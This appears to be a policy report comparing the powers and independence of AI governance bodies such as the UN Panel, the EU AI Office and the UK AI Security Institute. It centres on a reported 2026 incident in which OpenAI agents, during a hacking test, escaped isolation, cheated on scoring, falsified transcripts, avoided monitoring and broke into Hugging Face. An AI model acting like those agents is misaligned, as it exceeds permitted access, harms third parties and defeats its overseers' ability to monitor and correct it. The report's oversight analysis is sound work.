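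A standing committee would need members from outside the Panel, because otherwise the co-chairs and vice-chairs would enforce rules they wrote for themselves.

Tucker and colleagues think member states and the UN Secretariat should manage interests and funding. That's probably right for donations, but nothing in the resolution stops the UN Panel's 40 members from publishing their own declarations of interest now. The Panel doesn't need to wait as long as the IPCC, which adopted its conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, more than 20 years after its founding, after an outside review criticised it for not having one.

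### One scientist at the head of both reports

Bengio has chaired every edition of the Safety Report so far and co-chairs the UN Panel. Kahl notes that he also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute.

There are good reasons to give Bengio so many appointments. He is one of the most accomplished researchers in the field and, unlike many people with similar knowledge, he works mainly at a university and a non-profit rather than an AI company. The members of the UN Panel elected him themselves. Having him in both places also makes it easier to divide subjects between the two reports.

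The UK's payments to organisations that Bengio founded raise harder questions. Besides the £720,000 contract with Mila, the government awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, his non-profit, for a research project he leads. Neither sum is a personal payment to him. The LawZero grant comes from the Alignment Project, a research-funding programme at the UK AI Security Institute, and Bengio sits on the programme's advisory board. The institute also supplies most of the Safety Report's secretariat.

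Members of the House of Lords have asked how the government handled these overlaps. A minister replied that the Alignment Project's board has no role in choosing which projects get money, but did not say what interests board members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. When asked to publish the conflicts assessment for the Mila contract, or at least a summary, the government replied that the law requires it only to confirm that an assessment exists.

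Kahl complains that each institution that appointed Bengio checks its own decision, and that none has shown it considered how all his roles fit together. Kahl doesn't accuse Bengio of wrongdoing, but suggests, more tentatively, that one appointment may lead to the next. When the UK chose Bengio to chair the Safety Report, it cited his place on a UN advisory board as a credential. Several appointments might therefore look like independent judgements of his suitability when later institutions were partly relying on earlier ones.

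Shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem for readers than money. If Bengio overestimates how soon AI agents could escape human control, the same error could enter both reports. The Umeå researchers worry that the first UN report's priorities mirror the research interests of prominent members. That concern is stronger when one of those members also leads the other main report. LawZero, which works on safer AI, also stands to gain if governments spend more on the risks that both reports describe. Bengio presumably founded it because he was already worried about those risks, but outsiders can't verify that.

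The UN Panel is partly protected because Maria Ressa co-chairs it and Bengio can't decide its text alone. He has the final say over the text of the Safety Report, so a change there would make the most difference. His last documented term as its Chair ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no public record of a renewal. The UK could appoint someone else to chair the third edition and keep Bengio as a senior adviser. His knowledge would still be available, and the two reports would be a better check on each other.

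## What can a regulator do that these bodies cannot?

However independent they are, the writers of the Safety Report and the members of the UN Panel can't make a company answer a question. A regulator usually can, and it can punish a misleading answer. Six powers matter most for AI:

- Demanding documents. A regulator can order a company to hand over records, such as the results of its safety tests.
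- Testing models. It can require a company to give outside experts access to a model, so that they can run their own experiments.
- Setting binding rules. It can turn a general law into detailed requirements that companies have to follow.
- Delaying or withdrawing a release. This is release power, the legal power to decide whether a company may release a model or must withdraw it.
- Fining. It can make a company pay for breaking the rules or for refusing to cooperate.
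- Hearing appeals. A company that thinks a decision is wrong can ask someone else, usually a court, to overturn it.

### Who has which power

The entries in this table come from the documents that set up each body: the UK's 2024 procedures for the Safety Report, resolution 79/325 for the UN Panel, the UK government's 2023 paper introducing its institute, and the EU's AI Act with its implementing regulations. "No" means these documents do not give the body that power.

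| Power | Safety Report | UN Panel | UK AI Security Institute | EU scientific panel | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | No | No | No | Can ask the Commission to do it | Yes |
| Test models | No | No | Yes, if the company agrees | Members can, if the Commission appoints them | Yes, and it can compel access |
| Set binding rules | No | No | No | No | Partly; it adopts detailed rules under the Act |
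| Delay or withdraw a release | No | No | No | No, but it can issue an alert | Yes |
| Fine a company | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hear appeals | No | No | No | No | No; the EU's Court of Justice does |

The UK AI Security Institute depends on companies for access, so a company can decide which version of a model to share, how long the testers have with it, and whether to remove safeguards that hide what the model can do. The institute has no legal power to insist on more. If its staff find something alarming, they can warn the company and ministers, but they can't stop the release.

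Lacking the power to regulate may sometimes help an institute see some problems earlier than a regulator would, because a company has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to testers who can't fine it. This works least well when the company has something to hide.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to use its full powers since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

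Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can require a company to supply the documentation it must legally keep and any other information needed to check its compliance. If that isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly the risk that the most capable models could cause widespread damage to public health, safety or society.

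In July, the Commission set out what access its testers can get in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned during training) and the computers that run it, up to the level that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. This is useful because a company that could see the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

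Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company comply with the rules, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that ignores such a request, refuses access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

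These articles don't require a company to get the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Commission will usually act afterwards. In an emergency, it can order a company to keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it has to show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and make a prima facie finding (one that looks right at first sight) that the company has broken the Act. If a model was dangerous even though the company had followed all the rules, an emergency order would be harder to justify, but the Commission could still request the model's withdrawal under Article 93.

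So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In the autumn its AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents from both companies had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that it is disputed whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers contest the Act's reach. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

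### An expert panel that can raise an alarm

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts falls between an evidence-synthesis body and a regulator. The Commission announced its 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They help the AI Office develop tests, advise it on which models to classify as carrying systemic risk, and support national authorities that ask for help. They can also formally call for an investigation of a particular model.

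According to the European Commission, most of the members work at universities, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research groups or civil society organisations. No country has more than three members. Eleven members, including Bengio, are from outside the EU and the European Economic Area. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is from Ireland.

This panel's independence rules are stricter than the UN Panel's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars people from serving while they work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The secretariat must also publish each member's declaration of interests. The UN Panel's members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft could not have joined this panel, although former employees of those companies could.

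The EU panel is much closer to its host, the Commission, which appoints the members, decides who works on each task it requests, and runs the secretariat. The Commission also pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but it doesn't seem to pay for investigations they start themselves. By contrast, no government department assigns work to the UN Panel's members.

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a specific model. Under *Article 90*, the panel can issue one for either of two reasons:

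- It suspects that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level.
- It suspects that the model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 basic calculations, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, and the Commission can also classify a model that is equally capable or influential. A company with such a model then has extra duties, such as assessing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

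An alert must name a contact at the company and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add any other information it considers relevant, including evidence it has gathered itself. The procedure then has four steps:

1. At least 31 of the 60 members vote to issue the alert.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when it has the answer.
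3. The AI Office either closes the alert or decides to use the Commission's powers to demand documents, test the model or request measures. Before acting, it has to inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.
4. If it goes ahead, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

The Commission does not have to agree with the panel, but the AI Office must decide on the alert. A government that receives a worrying report from the UN Panel can ignore it.

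There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, mentions none. The panel may still have issued one, because it is unclear whether the secretariat has to publish alerts, and it can withhold trade secrets. The panel is also very new and first met in person on 23 November.

So far, it has helped enforcement mainly by supplying questions. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, members contributed to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices as a result.

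The panel cannot send such a request itself. A third of the members, or 20, must first authorise the member in charge of the task, called the rapporteur, to ask for the documents. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and two other contributors may read them. Most members voting on an alert might therefore have to rely on three colleagues' account of evidence they can't see.

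### The American order of June 2026

The United States has restricted the release of AI models under export control law instead of a law on AI safety. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

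Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. It disabled both for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

The shutdown reportedly lasted 18 days, which would mean it ended on 30 June. On that day, Mayer Brown wrote that the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners, so other customers may have waited longer.

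The public knows little about the evidence behind the order. The government did not disclose the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic said the letter did not specify the security concern, as Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It called this "a narrow potential jailbreak", according to *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) in RedState, a conservative outlet. Anthropic also said it had received no evidence that any jailbreak had led to harm.

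Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the evidence sound thin, and the government may have had information that it couldn't publish. But without seeing the order or the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was right. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law that raised legal questions. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

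No evidence-synthesis body could have acted that fast, since even a short brief takes weeks. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as the department seems to have believed, waiting for a scientific assessment would have been a serious mistake. But a scientific panel would have had to publish its reasons, so other researchers could have checked them.

### What power costs

The EU's procedure protects companies much better than the American order did, but it is slower. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, apart from confidential passages, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the Commission's file if they agree to keep it secret.

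The company can then go to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, not counting time when a case about its decision is before the court, so a dispute could easily continue after the model is no longer in use.

The UN Panel has none of these duties. It can criticise a company without showing it a draft, and a company that objects can publish a reply but has no decision to appeal. This makes the Panel's job easier but is less fair to the company if the Panel is wrong.

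A regulator can also act only where its law applies. If the AI Act turns out not to cover models that are still in testing, the Commission may be unable to punish a company for what those models do. The UN Panel wrote about the Hugging Face breach without having to settle that question first.

Regulatory power also attracts lobbying. A large company has more reason to spend money influencing an authority that could fine it €600 million than to influence a panel that could only embarrass it. Evidence-synthesis bodies still face some of this pressure because lawmakers may use their findings, but the link between their reports and a company's profits is much weaker.

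Finally, people with access to company secrets have to keep them. Members of the EU panel must sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the three who read a company's documents may use them only for the task they described in their request. The UN Panel's members would be much freer to publish what they learn from companies, but companies can refuse to tell them anything.

### What a panel without legal power cannot find out

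The October information requests show how legal power affects what a body can learn. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent them because it judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient. If the UN Panel had found the same documents insufficient, it could only have asked again or told its readers what was missing.

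Missing evidence can also bias a report. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests on a model, seven go well, and it publishes only those seven. A panel that reviews the published results will think the model is safer than it is, however careful its members are, because they don't know about the other three tests. A regulator can require the company to disclose all ten results and can fine it for leaving any out. The company could still hide results, but the risk of a fine gives it a reason not to.

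More access would not reveal everything, though. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies' safety claims depend on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The law doesn't compel companies to disclose these as decisions, so an official could have every test result and still not know why the company stopped testing when it did.

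Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, so that the AI Office could see them without dictating how companies should make them. The UN Panel or the Safety Report's writers could help draw one up, because the work would mostly take expertise and no legal power.

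## What could the UN Panel do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its AI models could hack software. It set up the agents to work separately, without direct internet access. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). No human directed the individual steps. The agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

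Several bodies with very different powers responded to the same event:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they could see | What they could compel | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July and 26 August | OpenAI | Its own models, logs and staff | Anything inside the company | Public disclosures, a pause in some training |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Nothing | A public report on the agents' behaviour |
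| 21 September | UN Panel | Company disclosures, METR's report and wider research | Nothing | A thematic brief without recommendations |
| 23 September | UN Security Council | Briefings from Bengio and three company leaders | In principle, action by every UN member state | A debate in which the major powers disagreed |
| 16 November | California | Public accounts, and OpenAI's records if the case proceeds | Documents and testimony, through a court | A lawsuit, still at an early stage |
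| 4 December (press report) | European Commission | OpenAI's answers to its questions | Documents and access to models | A reported plan for a formal investigation |

### OpenAI's two accounts

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting that Porcaro cites in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026).

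OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, but its first account was incomplete and probably wrong about the agents' goal. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI thought the agents were after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. An expert panel that had rushed out a brief in July would have repeated some of these mistakes.

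OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, acknowledges that one of the company's teams had noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July were apparently unaware of the message board, and the tests resumed.

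OpenAI was also the only body that could act immediately. It took the model mainly responsible out of use, paused one type of training on its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. No outside body appears to have ordered any of this, so OpenAI could decide when to start again.

Two members of the US Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to shut down its most powerful models, and would require the developer to have the technical means ready. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that companies would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only those outside "structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the bill might not have required the company to report the attack.

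### What METR saw in six days

METR, the non-profit that produced the time-horizon measurements, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had no legal right to any evidence and depended on an invitation from OpenAI.

The company planned a two-day visit but invited the three investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

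OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the incident. METR therefore could not examine why nobody acted on the warning in May. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out in the text.

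If METR published a harsh report, other companies might not invite outsiders in after a serious incident. Wijk and colleagues say this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their findings. A regulator with a right to the evidence has much less reason to worry about whether companies will invite it in.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR never presented this as a full investigation of the causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would have to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR thinks that could take weeks or months.

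### The UN Panel's first thematic brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, less than four weeks after the August reports. On its page for the brief, the Panel lists as evidence the disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Readers can check the main sources, but the Panel would probably have missed anything important that OpenAI left out and METR did not find.

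The Panel treats it as established that the agents communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated on an evaluation, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. It separately considers how the same mechanisms could make more capable agents more dangerous, but does not estimate how likely this is or when it might happen.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds in its press release that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief also acknowledges that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others think it highly unlikely. This improves on the Panel's July report, whose main paragraph on loss of control did not mention the doubters.

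The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it, and that all three came together in this incident: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. (A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what people intended.)

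By the Panel's definition, this was at most a temporary loss of control. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests after a security alert on 19 July. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that a company can fail to notice what its agents are doing than that it cannot stop them. But the Panel is right that stopping these agents is little evidence that companies could stop more capable ones, especially if those are better at hiding. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

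The Panel also said that a failure at one company can quickly affect organisations in other countries, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Two days later, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A panel that relies on published evidence will usually learn about such a case at the same time as the public.

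The Panel described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but it did not recommend a policy. The UN's own news service nevertheless put a recommendation in its headline, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026, reproduced by Global Issues). The Panel's press release encouraged this reading by quoting a member who said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

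### What "advance unedited version" means

The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for texts released before editing is finished. It released the brief early so that world leaders would have it during their annual gathering in New York, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026).

The label means that the wording may change, not that the scientists regard their findings as provisional. Signs of haste are easy to find. The press release, for example, prints the member's sentence about adapting safeguards twice in the same quotation.

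The Panel promised to post updated versions of the brief at the same address and keep the earlier ones available. On 30 September the only version on its page was still the one from 21 September, and critics writing on 6 October linked to that version. Anyone who quotes the brief in a law or a court filing should give the date of the version they used and check for a newer one.

Publishing early was reasonable, because a polished brief in November would have missed the leaders' meetings and most of the facts were already public. Early publication is riskier for the broad claims than for the facts, since leaders are likely to remember a phrase like "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" even if the Panel later softens it.

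### The Security Council meeting

The Center on International Cooperation reports that on 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Bengio and the heads of the two companies in the incident, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

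Bengio went well beyond the Panel's brief. He called for governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or release it. He told the Council that "many independent experts" had validated the agents' dangerous behaviour. That may be fair for the wider research, but the main independent investigation of this incident involved three people working for six days.

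Bengio and Altman agreed on one practical step, a shared system for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The Panel had reviewed incident reporting in other industries in its brief. But the idea was already common, so their agreement doesn't show that the brief persuaded Altman.

The governments were further apart. Shang and Tan (2026), in a Chinese-language article for Xinhua, report that France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, while Russia wanted each country to decide its own controls. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, said talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. The Council can bind every UN member, but that power was not much use on this subject because the United States is one of five countries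 that can veto its decisions.

### Is misalignment the wrong explanation?

Three of the Umeå researchers who had criticised the Panel's July report also objected to the brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel presented a company's failure as a technical mystery. They say the system did what OpenAI built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced limits.

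They also object to the Panel's language. When the Panel writes that "agent activity" caused a piece of software to fail, it leaves out the people who set up the test. Above all, they think the Panel gives too little weight to liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. A government can hold a company responsible for a past break-in whether or not it believes in a future catastrophe.

The Panel had anticipated some of this:

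- On security, the press release gives as the "immediate lesson" that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked".
- On company choices, the Panel explains in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".
- On liability, the Panel describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs. It warns that courts would face difficult questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to pay.

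The critics are wrong if they mean that the Panel ignored the company's role, but they have a better case about emphasis. The Panel put misalignment in the title and called it the "more insidious and grave concern", after covering security in one sentence. It also didn't always follow its own rule about language. It wrote that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group, which sounds like a claim about motives. It could have said that they continued with experiments that might have prevented them from getting a passing score.

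OpenAI's own findings also support the critics. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The company had not applied the safeguards that protect its customers, and its monitoring system did not cover the test. Both the test's design and the lack of monitoring were human decisions. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

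But these decisions don't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Some agents that found the message board declined to join in, and wrote that the attack was unethical. Others recognised that it was outside their task but carried on. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs. If training encouraged the behaviour, better security in one test would not remove it.

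The technical explanation also matters for liability. To prove that OpenAI was careless, a claimant would probably need to show what the company knew, or should have known, about how its training affected the agents. A finding of misalignment can therefore strengthen the case against a company, provided nobody treats it as an excuse.

Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in the same legal category as blasting with explosives. American law treats such activities as so dangerous that whoever carries them out generally has to pay for the resulting harm, even if they were careful. Applying this rule to AI would resolve one of the Panel's three difficulties, deciding whether a company was careful enough, but a court would still have to decide what caused the harm, and the company might be unable to pay for it.

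### What a lawsuit can find out that the brief could not

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The allegation overlaps with the Panel's remark about overlooked security practices, but the Panel did not decide whether anyone had broken the law.

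If the case goes ahead, California can seek internal documents and question witnesses under oath to find out who knew about the warning in May and why the tests continued. A court could then decide whether OpenAI was at fault and, if so, what it must do. If the AI Act applies, the European Commission could also demand records in the investigation it is reportedly planning.

The Panel could give governments a shared public account, which it did within two months of OpenAI's first disclosure, but it could not obtain those records, assign fault or order a remedy. Although its brief seems to have added few new facts, it brought together evidence from both companies and METR and related it to other research. A diplomat without technical staff could read it before the Security Council met instead of relying on OpenAI's version alone.

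A court case might take years, and a settlement could keep some documents secret, so the brief may remain one of the main accounts that governments have in common for some time. The Panel could make the next version more useful by listing the questions that public evidence cannot answer, such as why nobody acted in May and whether OpenAI's new training works. For each question, it could name who holds the records and which authorities have the power to demand them.

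## How can a report with no legal force change what governments do?

The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in could not make OpenAI or any government act. A report like this has to work through people who have power, such as ministers, negotiators, regulators and judges. Scientists who assessed radiation, ozone and climate change have influenced such people in at least five ways.

### Five routes from a report to a decision

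Experts can put a problem on governments' agenda. Ministers can't deal with every problem at once, and a warning from respected scientists gives them a reason to deal with one now. In the 1980s, meteorologists who met in Villach, Austria, became convinced that global warming might become serious within their lifetimes. They then pressed governments to act (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022, *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*). Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, although a severe American drought that summer had also drawn attention to the subject.

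A report can also give negotiators common terms and facts. Countries can't easily bargain over several greenhouse gases until they agree how to compare them. The IPCC supplied a measure called global warming potential, which converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over a set period. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited richer countries' emissions, a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on a period of 100 years. Over 20 years the figure would have been 56, because methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down quickly. The choice of period was therefore partly political, but once negotiators had accepted it, they could discuss targets without also debating how to compare the gases.

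Regulators use some findings to set numerical limits. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation has assessed radiation risks since 1955 without any power to regulate. Velasco and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the committee's findings to shape safety standards. In 1988 the committee raised its estimates of cancer risk after new research on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two years later, an independent commission of radiation experts cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. The agency and many governments adopted the lower limit, but it was not binding, and the United States kept the old one.

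Officials who already want to act can use a report to win arguments inside their own government. For example, an environment ministry seeking money for clean water has a stronger case to the finance ministry if it can cite an international assessment. This route became more important as governments hired more specialists. Haas's *Introduction* to a 1992 journal issue on experts and international policy reports that 118 countries set up environment and natural resource agencies between 1972 and 1982. In an earlier study of pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that ecologists and marine scientists had steered their own governments towards stronger controls.

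Finally, courts and campaigners can cite a report against a government that would rather ignore it. In 2007 the IPCC reported that developed countries would have to bring emissions 25% to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020 to have a good chance of limiting warming to about 2°C. Urgenda, a Dutch campaign group, sued its government for planning a smaller cut, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered a cut of at least 25%. The court based the legal duty on human rights law and took the figure from the IPCC's range. The government could hardly dispute the science, since it had helped to approve the IPCC's summary.

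### Three explanations of why advice fails

Governments ignore many reports, and researchers explain this in different ways. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argue that decision-makers use information only if they think it has enough of three qualities:

- Salience means that the information is relevant to a choice they face and arrives in time.
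- Credibility means that it meets scientific standards. People who can't check this themselves often judge by who took part.
- Legitimacy means that the process was fair and took account of different people's concerns.

A serious weakness in any one of these can make a report fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience because it addressed questions that didn't interest the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists.

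Improving one quality can also damage another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. This is a helpful warning for anyone who designs a panel, but it is weaker as a prediction. Cash and colleagues do not say how much of each quality is enough, and think this varies by issue and over time, so when a report fails, someone can nearly always find a quality it lacked.

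Haas concentrated on the experts rather than their reports. He described an "epistemic community" as a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Leaders have little need for such a network when they know what they want, but a crisis can leave them unsure even of their own interests, and then they turn to experts for an explanation. The experts' influence lasts longer if some of them get jobs in ministries or international secretariats.

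On this theory, advice usually fails because the experts split into factions, leaving politicians to decide on political grounds, or because the advice conflicts with the interests of powerful states. The evidence for the theory is limited. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, noted that most of the research looked narrowly at scientists and examined single cases. Researchers may well have chosen cases in which the experts seemed to have succeeded.

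Carol Weiss, who studied how American officials use research, expected research to have little direct influence. Researchers who build on her work usually distinguish three kinds of use. Use is instrumental when a finding changes a particular decision, conceptual when research gradually changes how people think about a problem, and symbolic when officials cite research to justify a decision they have already made or to delay one.

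Weiss thought instrumental use needed an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances", according to *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper. Someone with authority has to face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The findings have to be clear, arrive while that person is deciding, and not run against strong political interests. Weiss expected conceptual use to be more common. In a 1977 article quoted in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". But she warned that false ideas can spread this way as easily as true ones.

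### Ozone assessments and a treaty built to use them

The ozone layer protects life from harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They then tightened it repeatedly:

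| Meeting | What scientists had found | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs could destroy ozone, but the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute | Halve the use of CFCs by 1999 |
| London, 1990 | CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and halving their use would not close it | End the use of CFCs by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ozone was also thinning over populated regions in spring and summer | Bring the date for developed countries forward to 1996 |
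| Kigali, 2016 | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs, were powerful greenhouse gases | Cut the use of HFCs in stages |

The treaty gave the scientists a role by requiring governments to review its limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Governments could also bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already on the list without waiting for every country to ratify a new agreement. Each assessment therefore reached people with authority shortly before they made a decision that depended on it. These conditions are very close to the ones Weiss thought were rare.

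The treaty appears to have worked. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The hole varies with each year's weather, so one good season proves little. But Xinhua reported that the agency's head, Celeste Saulo, said the ozone layer had been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades.

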